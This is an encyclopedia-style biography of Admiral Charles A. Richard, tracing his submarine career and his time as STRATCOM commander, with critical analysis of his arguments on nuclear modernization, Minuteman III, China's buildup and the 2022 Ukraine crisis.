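# Admiral Charles A. Richard, submarine officer and commander of US Strategic Command

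## Education, submarine service and posts as an admiral, 1982 to 2019

Charles A. "Chas" Richard is a retired American admiral who ran the country's nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) from November 2019 to December 2022. He is from Decatur, Alabama. He entered the Navy in 1982 and spent most of the next four decades in nuclear-powered submarines or in offices that managed them. Since March 2026 he has been president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centers.

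### Strategic Command and the submarine force

STRATCOM is one of 11 unified commands, the headquarters through which the Pentagon directs forces from all the military services. Its main job is strategic deterrence, preventing a major attack by convincing an adversary that it would lose more than it gained. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. According to U.S. Strategic Command's *Admiral Charles A. Richard* (2019), an official biography from his first month in charge, the commander is responsible for the global command and control of US strategic forces and gives the president and the secretary of defense options for using them.

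The forces are land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, which Americans call the nuclear triad. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack, inform the president and carry orders to the forces.

American submarines come in two main kinds. Attack submarines hunt ships and other submarines and gather intelligence. Ballistic missile submarines hide at sea with nuclear missiles, so that an enemy who destroyed the bombers and land-based missiles would still face retaliation. Both kinds run on nuclear reactors, which need no air, so they can stay submerged until food runs low. In his 2018 farewell speech, the submarine force's outgoing commander, Vice Admiral Joseph Tofalo, said its 24,000 people made up about 4% of the Navy but operated a quarter of the Navy's warships and 70% of the nation's "accountable"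 nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Navy's *Commander, Submarine Forces Holds Change of Command* (2018).

Officers in the nuclear submarine force start as engineers. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear Navy, interviewed and chose every officer for it himself, and his successors continued the interviews. New officers learn to run a reactor, then join their first submarine, where they stand watch and lead a small division of sailors. Those who stay return to sea as department heads, often as the engineer in charge of the propulsion plant, and later as executive officer, the second in command. They usually take command of a submarine after 15 years or more. Richard took command of an attack submarine 19 years after graduating.

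### Education and early service

Richard graduated with honors from the University of Alabama in 1982. His degree was in electrical engineering, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Adm. Charles A. Richard, USN (Ret.)*. He later earned master's degrees in engineering management from the Catholic University of America and in national security studies from the Naval War College.

His early boats were USS Portsmouth, USS Asheville and USS Scranton, all Los Angeles-class attack submarines, the Navy's main type from the 1980s on. STRATCOM lists them without giving dates or his jobs aboard. Ashore, he was squadron engineer for Submarine Squadron 8 and worked on the submarine warfare staff at the Pentagon.

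Richard learned his trade in submarines built for hunting and spying. His official biographies list no ballistic missile submarines among his ships, and he began working with nuclear weapons later, through shore-based commands.

### NR-1 and USS Parche

Both vessels Richard commanded were unusual. NR-1 was the smallest nuclear submarine the Navy ever operated, about 45 meters long and 400 tons, with a crew of roughly ten. The Navy never formally named or commissioned it. It could work at 3,000 feet and had wheels for resting on the seabed, viewing ports, lights, cameras and a mechanical arm. It moved at only about four knots, so a support ship towed it to work sites. Crews used it to search for lost objects, survey the seabed and service underwater equipment. In 1986 its crew helped recover pieces of the space shuttle Challenger.

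The biographies give no years for Richard's command of NR-1, so it is hard to connect him with particular expeditions, such as the 1997 search with the explorer Robert Ballard for Roman merchant ships between Sardinia and Sicily. The Federation of American Scientists hosts an account of that search.

Richard took command of the submarine USS Parche in September 2001 and deployed twice, according to a speech by Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who commanded submarines in the Pacific. Sullivan gave the speech at the boat's decommissioning in October 2004, and the Naval Submarine League published it. The crew earned a Navy Unit Commendation and a Presidential Unit Citation, an award for extraordinary heroism in very hazardous conditions. The citation was Parche's ninth, and Sullivan called the boat the most decorated ship in Navy history. Local reporter Chris Barron (2004), in *A silent warrior's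 final day*, reported that Richard gave up command on the day of the decommissioning, 19 October, and that one of his deployments, in 2002, lasted 122 days.

Sullivan described Parche as a platform for "Ocean Engineering, Research, Development, Test and Evaluation". During an overhaul between 1987 and 1991, a shipyard had added a 100-foot hull section from which the crew could send out divers or equipment without surfacing. Bob Hamilton, a newspaper reporter who covered defense, found that the Navy would acknowledge only "intelligence gathering and underwater salvage". In *The Submarine That Made (Unwritten) History Retires*, he added that the Navy had publicly discussed only one deployment, a Mediterranean patrol in 1975.

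Journalists have reported more about Parche's missions. Hamilton wrote that its crews tapped a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk for five years, until Ronald Pelton, an analyst at the National Security Agency, sold the secret to Moscow. The evidence for the tapping is strong, since the tap is on display at the former KGB headquarters. Barron also relayed reports that crews recovered lost Soviet weapons from the seabed and, after the Cold War, watched Iraq, Iran, China and North Korea, but he did not present these reports as established fact.

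Almost none of this concerns Richard, who was a junior officer when the cable tapping ended in the 1980s. The only public facts about his three years in command are two deployments, the length of one of them, and two unit awards. The reason for the ninth citation is uncertain. Hamilton linked it to a Mediterranean deployment in 2002, while Barron linked it to the final deployment, which ended in September 2004.

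### Squadron 17, the Pentagon and the study of unmanned systems

After Parche, Richard held more senior posts ashore, though neither STRATCOM nor the Navy gives dates for them. He commanded Submarine Squadron 17 at Bangor, Washington, his first listed command of ballistic missile submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. He was also chief of staff to the commander of submarines in the Atlantic. In Washington, D.C., he served as executive assistant and naval aide to the under secretary of the Navy, the department's second-ranking civilian, and as director of resources for the under secretary of defense for policy.

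As a captain, he also served in the Strategic Studies Group, a small body at the Naval War College that worked on long-range questions for the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer. The Navy formed a new group each year, and Richard was one of ten senior fellows in the 28th, alongside officers from the Marine Corps, Coast Guard and Air Force. The group studied how to integrate air, surface and underwater drones into the structure of the fleet.

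The group's report does not seem to be public, so its conclusions have to come from secondhand accounts. The host of a Brookings (2009) event that November told the audience that the Strategic Studies Group was examining the operational questions that unmanned systems raise. Defense.info's *Preparing the Way* (2021) reports that the Navy asked the group whether it was feasible to bring unmanned systems into the inventory, and that the answer was to go "full speed ahead". Defense.info does not give the group's number, but the question matches the 28th group's subject so closely that the advice is probably theirs. Nothing shows what Richard himself contributed to it.

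### From global strike to deputy commander of STRATCOM

Richard's first post as a flag officer (rear admiral or above) was at STRATCOM, where he was deputy commander of the Joint Functional Component Command for Global Strike from about 2012 to 2013. This part of the headquarters planned long-range attacks with nuclear and conventional weapons. In that job, a submariner learns about the whole nuclear triad, not only its submarines, and how planners match weapons to targets.

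He then took command of Submarine Group 10 at Kings Bay, Georgia, home of the Atlantic ballistic missile submarines. The usual dates for this command are 2013 to 2015, though his official biographies omit them. These dates are consistent with the Navy's record of Tofalo's career, because Richard succeeded Tofalo in both this post and the next. Tofalo left Group 10 for the Pentagon in December 2013 and left the Pentagon to lead the submarine force in September 2015.

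From 2015 to 2016 Richard was director of undersea warfare at the Pentagon, a post the Navy calls N97. The director plans and budgets for buying submarines, modernizing them and keeping them ready, but does not command any. He therefore has a large say in what the force will look like decades later. By the summer of 2019 another admiral, Thomas Ishee, had the job, and he described its priorities in the submarine force's official magazine, Undersea Warfare (2019). The Navy wanted at least ten ballistic missile submarines operational at all times and had little margin for achieving this. It had extended the service life of its aging Ohio-class boats to 42 years and was trying to keep their replacement, the Columbia class, on schedule for a first patrol by October 2030.

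President Obama then nominated him as deputy commander of STRATCOM, with promotion to vice admiral, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *Rear Adm. Charles Richard Nominated as US Strategic Command Deputy Commander*. The post is at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. He started in September 2016, according to *VADM Charles Richard*, a conference biography from the National Defense Industrial Association, and stayed until the summer of 2018.

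### Submarine Forces, 2018 to 2019

On 3 August 2018 Richard again succeeded Tofalo, in three linked jobs at Norfolk, Virginia. As Commander, Submarine Forces, he set the direction of the American submarine force. As Commander, Submarine Force Atlantic, he had operational command of every submarine with a home port on the Atlantic coast. As Commander, Allied Submarine Command, he was NATO's principal adviser on submarine plans, operations and doctrine.

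At the ceremony, Richard told the crews, "Prepare for battle!" The message got attention, but he presented it as Tofalo's instruction, which he was keeping. He explained that a force has to be ready for war if it hopes to avoid one, which is the usual argument for deterrence.

Richard described changes to attack submarine training at the Naval Submarine League's annual symposium on 7 November 2018. For years crews had trained mainly for peacetime work, much of it intelligence gathering in shallow, crowded waters. He wanted them to train to fight Russian or Chinese submarines. He had restructured their training period and cut duplication from the process that certifies a boat for deployment. The main inspection, the Tactical Readiness Evaluation, had become the Combat Readiness Evaluation.

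He also wanted competition in everything. "I want to produce winners and losers just like we do in battle," he told the symposium, as quoted in USNI News' *Navy Creating Attack Sub Aggressor Unit to Train to Fight Against Russia* (2018). He argued that a fixed standard is the wrong test for a warship. A crew can meet every requirement and still lose to a better crew, and a submarine crew that loses in battle may die.

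The most concrete proposal was an aggressor squadron, a team of active-duty sailors, reservists and civilians whose only job would be to study enemy submarines and imitate them in training. Naval aviators had long had a similar program, the Topgun school. Richard also said the force was working on 26 major future projects and 13 "rapid capability initiatives", but most of the details were classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them succeeded.

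The War Zone's *U.S. Navy Wants Aggressor Submarine Unit To Mimic Russian and Chinese Subs* welcomed the squadron but pointed to two weaknesses. First, the squadron would have no boats of its own and would have to borrow time on operational submarines, which a maintenance backlog had already made scarce. USS Boise, for example, was on course to miss more than two years of service. Second, an American crew in an American nuclear submarine can copy an opponent's tactics but not the sound of the opponent's boat. This weakness is harder to address because better scheduling cannot fix it. Russia and China were both developing very quiet diesel-electric submarines, a type the US Navy no longer operates. When the Navy leased one from Sweden in the mid-2000s, the Swedish boat scored simulated kills on American submarines and slipped inside carrier groups undetected.

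The Navy established the aggressor squadron between the spring and summer of 2019 within the Undersea Warfighting Development Center, with elements in Groton, Connecticut, and San Diego, The War Zone reported in *The Navy Now Has A Submarine Aggressor Squadron*. Its early subjects included electronic warfare. Rear Admiral Daryl Caudle, then in charge of submarines in the Pacific, told a panel that the sea phase of the Submarine Command Course, which trains future captains, was now "all about combat", USNI News (2019) reported. He said students also saw more of the highly classified war plans they might one day have to carry out. In his column in Undersea Warfare that summer, Richard listed smaller changes, among them "baseball cards" on enemy forces for students and crews, and classroom exercises in which Americans fought a simulated enemy instead of each other.

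An article in the same issue describes an early briefing Richard received on artificial intelligence. In 2017 a junior submarine officer, Lieutenant Austin Anderson, taught himself machine learning and tried it on two old problems: identifying sonar contacts, and working out their position and movement well enough to aim a weapon. Most of the Pentagon officials his small team first approached were skeptical. In 2018 the team briefed Richard, who was about to take over the submarine force, and Rear Admiral Dollaga, who had just left the Undersea Warfighting Development Center. The effort became Project Harbinger. In less than a year its members built a data pipeline for training the algorithms, fielded a prototype device and ran their code on an operational submarine. Two of the project's advocates wrote the article, and they may overstate its success. They credit Dollaga, who spent two hours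 with the team and found an officer to lead the work, but say only that Richard received the briefing.

At the next symposium, on 6 November 2019, Richard reported results. Burgess (2019), in *Submarines Among Last U.S. Asymmetric Advantages, Admiral Tells Symposium*, quoted him on what happened when two crews fought each other in simulators: "The book goes out the door in about the first five minutes." He called the change in the force over little more than a year "breathtaking". He argued that undersea warfare was one of the last American advantages that competitors could not counter, though they were working hard to do so. Navies have always tried to hide submarines from sonar and electronic sensors, but Richard wanted designers to worry also about wakes, which an adversary might learn to detect. He also thought the country had become too slow, and said it had to get back to the speed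 with which NASA had put men on the moon two and a half years after the Apollo 1 fire.

It is hard to say how much of the turn toward combat was Richard's doing. The revised version of the plan behind it, the U.S. Navy's *Commander's Intent* (2018), is dated March of that year, five months before he arrived, and already called for a force ready to shift abruptly to combat. Caudle helped shape the changes and continued them after succeeding him. A year later, in USNI News' *Submarine Force Changing Training, Acquisition to Focus on Warfare Against Sophisticated Adversary* (2020), Caudle was still describing a "cultural shift" in progress. Richard can fairly claim credit for the pace of the changes, since within about a year of his taking command the aggressor squadron existed and crews were fighting each other in simulators.

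There is little public evidence on whether those crews would have done better in a war. It consists of Richard's own reports and the praise of his superior, Admiral Christopher Grady, who said at the handover on 12 November 2019 that the force was more prepared for a high-end fight than ever. Such praise is customary at ceremonies. The U.S. Navy's *Submarine Force Welcomes a New Commander* (2019) records that Richard used part of his remarks there to complain that the commands supporting the fleet had not yet met the fleet's standards. He also told the audience that "Prepare to be tested" would be the first thing he said at STRATCOM, where he was due the following week.

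## Taking over Strategic Command and arguing for modernization, 2019 to 2021

President Trump nominated Richard on 15 October 2019 to succeed General John Hyten as commander of STRATCOM. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Richard on 24 October, the Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 31 October, and he took command on 18 November. It was his third posting there. Hyten became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. According to STRATCOM, Hyten said at the handover that he could think of no one more qualified to lead the command.

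### What he told senators and what he inherited

Richard told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was one of the last officers on active duty whom Rickover had interviewed (*Hearing to Consider the Nomination of*, 2019). He then argued briefly that the country needs all three legs of the triad because submarines are the most likely to survive an attack, land-based missiles respond fastest, and bombers let a president send a visible signal while people stay in control of the weapon on its way. He opposed a promise never to use nuclear weapons first because he thought it would unsettle allies who rely on American protection. He also opposed taking missiles off alert, saying that both sides might race to put them back on in a crisis.

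When Senator Josh Hawley asked him to repeat an argument about cost, Richard said the new weapons would take about 3.5% of the defense budget, on top of the 3.5% already spent on existing ones, and that this came to "a fraction of a percent" of everything the nation spends money on. That is correct if only the new weapons are counted. The defense budget was then roughly $700 billion and the federal government spent about $4.4 trillion a year, so the new weapons would take a little over half a percent of federal spending. Including upkeep of the old forces brings the share to about 1%.

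Three years before Richard took over STRATCOM from Hyten, it had also run military operations in space and cyberspace, but both had since moved to commands of their own. In 2018, however, Secretary of Defense James Mattis had given STRATCOM more responsibility for modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes Hyten's testimony to Congress in March 2019. He said he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, but the system was 50 years old and would need replacing in about a decade.

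A new NC3 Enterprise Center, which answered to Richard, set the requirements for the replacement and worked out how the parts should fit together. The armed services, not STRATCOM, had the authority to buy the equipment, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief oversaw the buying. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether this arrangement worked, Richard said he had no concerns "today" and promised to keep looking. Senator Angus King asked whether Richard could reach the president, and the president could reach the forces, if Russian missiles were coming at two in the morning and the satellites and telephones were down. Richard said yes, but the details that would support his answer are secret.

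Richard later explained that the nuclear command, control, and communications system (NC3) was so hard to modernize because it consisted of 204 separate systems that no single new machine would replace. He planned to improve it in increments, using experiments with each to inform the next, rather than take delivery of it once, as the Navy does with a submarine it sails for 42 years. The first increment would strengthen NC3's satellites and its protection against hacking and code-breaking, and would begin to let operators rearrange the network during a conflict, he said in U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with the Defense Writers Group* (2021).

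### The case for replacing everything together

Richard spent much of his first two years in command arguing for modernization, starting with the age of the nuclear forces. The Ohio-class submarines were designed to last 30 years, and the Navy was stretching that to 42. A submarine's steel hull is squeezed on each dive and released when it surfaces, and after enough cycles, he told the Senate, "you just do not want to get in the tube anymore." The land-based Minuteman III missile had a planned life of ten years and was heading for 60. The B-52 bomber might reach 100. Parts of the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) predated the internet, and he compared adding cyber defenses to them with fitting a modern engine computer to a 1973 Chevrolet.

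Earlier governments had put off the replacements, so all of them now fell due together. Senator Jack Reed warned at the hearing that at least one program would likely be delayed, since the country had never tried to do everything at once. Richard agreed that the programs needed close watching. He was blunter in May 2021, saying in Brookings' *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization* (2021) that planners had once built slack into the forces to cover technical failures and unexpected threats. The Pentagon had used up that slack to make its purchasing schedules easier, he said, and he had "nothing more to offer operationally."

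At Brookings, Richard gave two reasons against giving up one leg of the nuclear triad to save money. First, the planning standard required the forces to be able to carry out everything the president asked of them even after losing a whole leg to an enemy or a technical fault, and a country with two legs that lost one would have only a single type of weapon left. Second, he said, no leg could make up for the loss of another in the near term, and the chance to arrange things differently had passed about a decade earlier. He added that the United States already had only two legs from day to day, because it had taken its bombers off nuclear alert after the Cold War and would need time and a presidential order to bring them back.

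He also argued that some mistakes would be permanent or nearly so. If Congress regrets canceling an ordinary weapon, it can usually buy the weapon later at a higher price. But once the factories and specialists behind nuclear weapons are gone, he said, rebuilding them takes five or ten years. He said Americans had already forgotten how to do the work in some areas because nobody had needed to do it for 30 years.

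Richard's case is coherent, but its weakest point is that it takes as given the strategy that presidents had assigned him and works out what he needed to carry it out. He stated this premise openly. In U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies Web Series* (2020), he said that if the country cut far enough, "I'm going to have to ask for a new policy." Many of his critics wanted a new policy. Someone who thinks the United States should ask less of its nuclear forces can accept everything he said about rusting hulls and the absence of slack and still not want to replace every system.

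### The critics and the Minuteman dispute

The land-based missiles drew most of the criticism. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who wants to use the missiles in reply to a large attack has to launch them before the incoming warheads land. Defense One (2021) put the limit at seven minutes after detection. The fear is that a false alarm could push a president into starting a nuclear war. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association told Defense One that the missiles were the "least valuable and least stabilizing" part of the triad, and the outlet noted that former defense secretary William Perry had suggested getting rid of them.

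At Brookings, Richard responded to the worry that a president would have to decide too quickly whether to launch the land-based missiles. He rejected the phrase "hair-trigger alert" and compared the missiles to a parked car, which starts in a second but has never been known to drive off by itself. He said nuclear weapons have scores of technical and human safeguards, which addresses the fear of an accidental launch better than the fear of a hurried decision. On hurried decisions, he said that his plans always left the president other options and that the rules forbade him to write a plan that required an urgent decision. A president could wait and rely on the submarines, but might lose the land-based missiles by waiting, and critics worry that this risk would create pressure to launch quickly.

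Richard also argued to the Mitchell Institute that removing the land-based missiles would be one of the quickest ways to help China become America's nuclear equal, "because you just made their problem a lot easier." An attacker needs hundreds of accurate warheads to destroy about 400 missiles in separate silos. Without those missiles, it would have far fewer targets: a few submarine and bomber bases, the command centers, and whichever submarines it could find at sea.

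The sharpest dispute was about whether the Air Force could keep Minuteman III in service instead of buying a new missile, then called the Ground-Based Strategic Deterrent and now Sentinel. "You cannot life extend Minuteman III," Richard told the Defense Writers Group in January 2021. He had just seen one at Hill Air Force Base. He said that some of the drawings no longer existed and that the people who understood others were dead. In the same answer he made the milder claims that extending the missile's life was not cost-effective and would soon be impossible.

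Reif disputed the claim about cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the missiles, cited official studies as evidence that the Air Force could keep extending their service lives for decades, and quoted an Air Force analyst who called the refurbished missiles "basically new missiles except for the shell."

Later events favored the critics on both points. Sentinel's estimated cost rose by 81%, a figure the Federation of American Scientists has cited in its campaign for closer scrutiny of the program. Its *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* concluded that the Air Force had been badly wrong to assume a new missile would cost less than an extension. In 2025 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found it feasible to operate Minuteman III through 2050, though the risk could rise, as Arms Control Today's *GAO* reported. The Air Force has a limited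 number of old missiles to use in tests, and in March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the second commander after Richard, was answering questions in Congress about how to ration them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sentinel delays keep pressure on aging Minuteman III, STRATCOM says* (2026). Richard was right that the missile was old and awkward to maintain, but wrong to say that nobody could extend its life. His argument that a new missile would have better protection against hacking does not depend on that claim.

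At Brookings, Richard's host, Michael O'Hanlon, suggested a compromise in which the country would shrink the missile force, use the retired missiles for tests, and delay the replacement. Richard did not say whether this would work, and instead talked about the size of the federal budget and how rarely the country has to make such a purchase.

Critics also said that the United States was starting an arms race. Richard told the Mitchell Institute that he did not understand the charge. He said Russia had begun modernizing 15 years earlier and was 70% finished, China was not far behind, and the American response had been "to do nothing". The order of events supports him on new missiles and submarines, but "nothing" leaves out the Air Force's spending on rebuilding Minuteman. Richard also said he thought the United States was the only nation ever to have cut its nuclear forces unilaterally, but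 Britain and France both made unilateral cuts after the Cold War, and South Africa dismantled its whole arsenal.

### The Proceedings essay

In February 2021 Richard published "Forging 21st-Century Strategic Deterrence" in Proceedings, the US Naval Institute's monthly magazine. In its best-known sentence, he asked the military to stop assuming that nobody would use nuclear weapons and to treat their use as "a very real possibility", as quoted in BizPac Review's *Only took 2 weeks* (2021). He warned that in a regional crisis, Russia or China might turn to nuclear weapons if it were losing a conventional war and thought defeat would threaten its government or the state.

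The sentence reads like a prediction only out of context. Elsewhere in the essay, in a passage that The Washington Times (2021) printed, Richard wrote that STRATCOM rated the probability of nuclear use as "low, but not 'impossible'". His complaint was that officers, after two decades of fighting enemies who had no nuclear weapons, had stopped asking what would happen to their plans if somebody used one. He told the newspaper that he had written the essay in September to energize Navy leaders.

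In 2020, STRATCOM began producing a formal estimate of how likely deterrence was to fail, called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure. Staff combined reports from the other commands with their best attempt to reproduce how an adversary's leaders would weigh their choices. Richard admitted to the Mitchell Institute that this was an analytic process applied to "something that is fundamentally subjective", and said the estimated risk was currently low. He gave no number, so outsiders cannot tell whether the risk had risen since the 1990s or by how much, and "very real possibility" could mean one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand. His advice does not depend on a precise figure, since even a small chance of nuclear war is a good reason to plan for it, but the figure matters more in deciding how much to spend.

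The essay also drew a reply in China's People's Daily Online, where Jiang (2021), in *U.S. Strategic Command chief's warning of nuclear war groundless*, rejected the idea that a nuclear war with China was a real possibility. Richard had already discounted China's promise, in place since the 1960s, never to use nuclear weapons first, writing that this policy "could change in the blink of an eye." He had told the Mitchell Institute that America's own policy against unrestricted submarine warfare ended on the day of Pearl Harbor.

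### The claim of a Chinese breakout

Richard's language about China hardened quickly. At his hearing in 2019 he said that the United States could cope with China's buildup if it replaced the triad on schedule. By July 2020 he expected China to be a "strategic peer" by the end of the decade. In May 2021 he said China was no longer a "lesser included case", Pentagon jargon for a threat that forces meant for a bigger enemy can also handle. He argued that the United States would soon have to deter two nuclear peers at once, and that it would have to deter each differently because their leaders make decisions differently.

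In *STRATCOM Commander Makes a Misleading Sales Pitch before Congress*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Wilson and Isaacs (2021) criticized Richard's testimony that April. They accused him of exaggerating China's power to make it seem equal to Russia's in order to sell new weapons. They also thought he was asking for nuclear dominance. A writer at Warrior Maven, a defense website, went through his remarks and found no call for the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

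In June and July 2021, independent researchers studying commercial satellite images found two large fields of missile silos under construction in western China. "We are witnessing a strategic breakout by China," Richard said on 12 August in Huntsville, Alabama, in his *Address to the Space and Missile Defense Symposium on China's 'Strategic Breakout'* (2021). He put each field at nearly 120 silos and jokingly asked the researchers to keep looking, since the government normally had to pay people to do it.

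He admitted that no military manual defined "strategic breakout", but he used the term to mean that China was acquiring the means to carry out any plausible nuclear strategy. It was fielding missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets, submarines with longer-range missiles and an aircraft that could launch a ballistic missile. It was also moving much of its force to higher readiness, so that it could fire on warning of an attack. He argued that a country that wants only minimum deterrence, or just enough weapons to retaliate, would not need all of this.

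Richard said "it doesn't matter" why China was building the silos. That is a reasonable attitude for a commander who has to plan against whatever weapons exist, but it is a poor guide to policy. The silos fit two explanations that call for different responses. If Chinese leaders feared that an American first strike could destroy their small force, more American weapons would give them a reason to build still more. If they wanted to be able to threaten the United States during a war over Taiwan, American restraint might encourage them.

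Pentagon estimates of China's arsenal support Richard's claim about its growth. In its 2020 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon put the number of operational warheads in the low 200s and expected the stockpile to at least double within a decade. Richard wrote in his essay that it could triple or quadruple. In November 2021, three months after the Huntsville speech, the Pentagon raised its forecast beyond his, to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. In its December 2025 report, it put the stockpile in the low 600s through the end of 2024, which meant China had roughly tripled its arsenal in about four years. The Pentagon also reported that production had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

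Independent estimates also show a fast buildup, but with a higher starting point and slower growth than the Pentagon's figures. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that China had 320 warheads in 2020, 350 in 2021 and about 600 in 2025, a little less than double the 2020 figure. The starting points differ partly because the Pentagon counted only operational warheads in 2020.

The United States had 3,750 warheads in its stockpile in September 2020, 12 to 18 times as many as China, depending on the estimate of China's stockpile. It now has about 3,700 to China's 600, or about six times as many. If China reaches 1,000 in 2030 and the American stockpile doesn't change, the United States will still have more than three times as many. Wilson and Isaacs were right that China's stockpile was nowhere near the size of Russia's in 2021, and that remains true.

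Richard anticipated this comparison at Huntsville. He called the size of a stockpile "a crude measure" and said that accuracy, range, readiness and training mattered too. He added that treaty limits made two-thirds of the American stockpile unavailable to him, and that he had to deter Russia and North Korea with the same weapons. The fraction is about right. The New START treaty with Russia allowed 1,550 deployed warheads by its own counting rules, around 40% of the 3,750 in the stockpile, and the actual number deployed was lower. But the rest were in reserve, and the United States could have loaded many of them onto missiles and bombers if it had left the treaty.

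The Pentagon judged in its December 2025 report that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the roughly 300 silos in its three fields, which some analysts had suspected might be decoys. That is a large new force, but counting every silo as a missile in 2021 would have overstated the number of missiles for years. "Breakout" fairly described the pace of the buildup, but "peer" is accurate only by Richard's own definition, which can't be checked by counting weapons because it depends on what China can do with them.

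### The vice chairman shortlist

In October 2021, with Hyten about to retire, Politico reported that Richard was on the shortlist to succeed him again, this time as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. President Biden chose Admiral Christopher Grady, and Richard stayed at STRATCOM.

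## Ukraine, a disputed missile and retirement, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. President Vladimir Putin warned that day that any country that got in Russia's way would face consequences it had never seen, and three days later he put his nuclear forces on what he called a special mode of combat duty. The Biden administration did not raise American alert levels. Richard, who had spent two years telling officers to stop assuming that nobody would use nuclear weapons, now had to run STRATCOM through a nuclear crisis.

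### STRATCOM during the invasion

In his *2022 Deterrence Symposium Opening Remarks*, given in Nebraska on 27 July, Richard said that his command had been "at battle stations since about January", weeks before the invasion. He joined a House subcommittee hearing on 1 March by video from his headquarters (House Armed Services Committee, 2022).

Richard described some of the work in a speech in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 August, published as *Space and Missile Defense Imperatives* (2022). For the first time in STRATCOM's history, his staff wrote a "commander's estimate" for a real crisis, formally judging what it would take to keep deterrence working. They also introduced graded readiness levels for protecting NC3, similar to the DEFCON scale for the armed forces. Crews kept Looking Glass in the air continuously for extended periods. This flying command post can pass orders to the nuclear forces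 if the ground headquarters is destroyed. Richard gave no dates or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how far any of this went beyond normal practice.

That spring the Pentagon canceled a Minuteman III test launch to avoid alarming Russia, and in August it postponed another while China was holding exercises around Taiwan. Richard told the Huntsville audience that such tests were routine and stabilizing, and that the country had carried one out during the Cuban missile crisis. The 1962 launch is a poor example of a stabilizing test. The political scientist Scott Sagan has described it as one of the hidden dangers of the crisis, because Soviet leaders could have mistaken it for an attack. Richard also predicted that the August delay would be short, and the Air Force launched the missile five days later.

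Richard said in his written testimony of 8 March, *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (2022), that Russia was backing the invasion with "the coercive potential of the world's largest nuclear arsenal." He called this nuclear coercion. Putin could benefit from owning thousands of nuclear weapons without firing one, since the threat alone gave NATO a reason to stay out of the fighting. On 4 May, Richard told senators that China was watching closely and would probably use the same method, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Nuclear Weapons Council* (2025).

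"The thing I am worried about is limited use of tactical nuclear," Richard said in a lecture on 17 May at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. He did not expect an all-out surprise attack. Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for a battlefield or a region, and no treaty limited how many Russia could have. Richard thought Russian leaders might believe they could fire one or a few without starting a full nuclear war, a belief he called flawed and dangerous. He told the same audience that he was confident of maintaining deterrence "right now."

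Russia's conventional missile attacks made the problem harder. By Richard's count, Russia had fired more than 2,000 guided weapons by July of types that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and someone watching such a missile on radar cannot tell which it has.

Richard's worry about limited nuclear use was reasonable. That autumn, evidence that Russian military leaders had discussed using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine alarmed American officials. But he overstated how new the threats were when he told reporters in July that he could not remember anything like them, even in the Cold War (transcript, *2022 Deterrence Symposium Adm. Richard Media Availability*, 2022). In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France in letters to their governments.

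He was also careless about Taiwan in his May lecture, where he said that China's "stated goal" was to unify the island with the mainland by 2027. China has announced no such date. In Congress and in his August speech he said, more carefully, that China wanted its military to be able to take Taiwan by then.

### Two nuclear opponents at once

In March 2022 Richard told the Senate that the United States already faced two nuclear peers, years earlier than he had once expected. The administration's Nuclear Posture Review, released to the public that October, described the same problem but placed it later, saying the country would face two major nuclear powers as competitors by the 2030s.

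In the August speech, Richard gave his fullest public explanation of why this was new. "A three party problem does not devolve into two simultaneous two party problems," he said. In the Cold War, American planners had one main opponent and could judge their forces against the worst it might do. With two opponents, he repeated, they cannot simply compare the American arsenal with China's. If the United States used much of its arsenal in a war with one country, it would have less left to deter the other.

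Planners also have to consider that Russia or China could start a war alone, or that the two could cooperate. One could also act opportunistically, for example if China attacked Taiwan while American forces were busy in Europe. Richard repeated that each country had to be deterred differently, but he did not say in the speech which threats would suit which country. (STRATCOM's transcript, Richard's *2022 Space and Missile Defense Symposium*, has "optimistically" instead of "opportunistically", and puts Russia's weapons outside the treaty at more than 10,000 instead of more than 2,000.)

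He compared the situation to orbits, saying that two bodies can settle into a stable orbit without any help but "exactly zero" arrangements of three can. The physics is wrong, since the Sun, the Earth and the Moon have kept a stable arrangement for billions of years, and thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit with nothing steering them. Richard admitted that he did not know what the comparison meant for political forces, and his argument does not depend on it.

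Richard said that for 30 years the Pentagon had put one commander in charge of each conflict and sent that person resources. In a regional war against Russia or China, three commanders would need support at the same time: one defending the American homeland, one fighting the regional war, and the head of STRATCOM keeping the war from becoming nuclear. He also thought officers relied too much on restraint. Careful targeting and reassuring messages would not be enough against an opponent that could escalate at will, so they had to be backed by an "or else".

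Richard did not ask for a larger arsenal in these speeches. When an Omaha reporter asked in July whether the country needed one, he said the Pentagon should review its needs much more often than it had over the previous 10 or 20 years, because nobody knew where China's buildup would end. He put more emphasis on deterrence theory, which he said STRATCOM was rewriting. He also said that the command's own expertise had declined since the Cold War, and that the country needed an effort comparable to the founding of the RAND Corporation, the research institute where much of the original theory came from.

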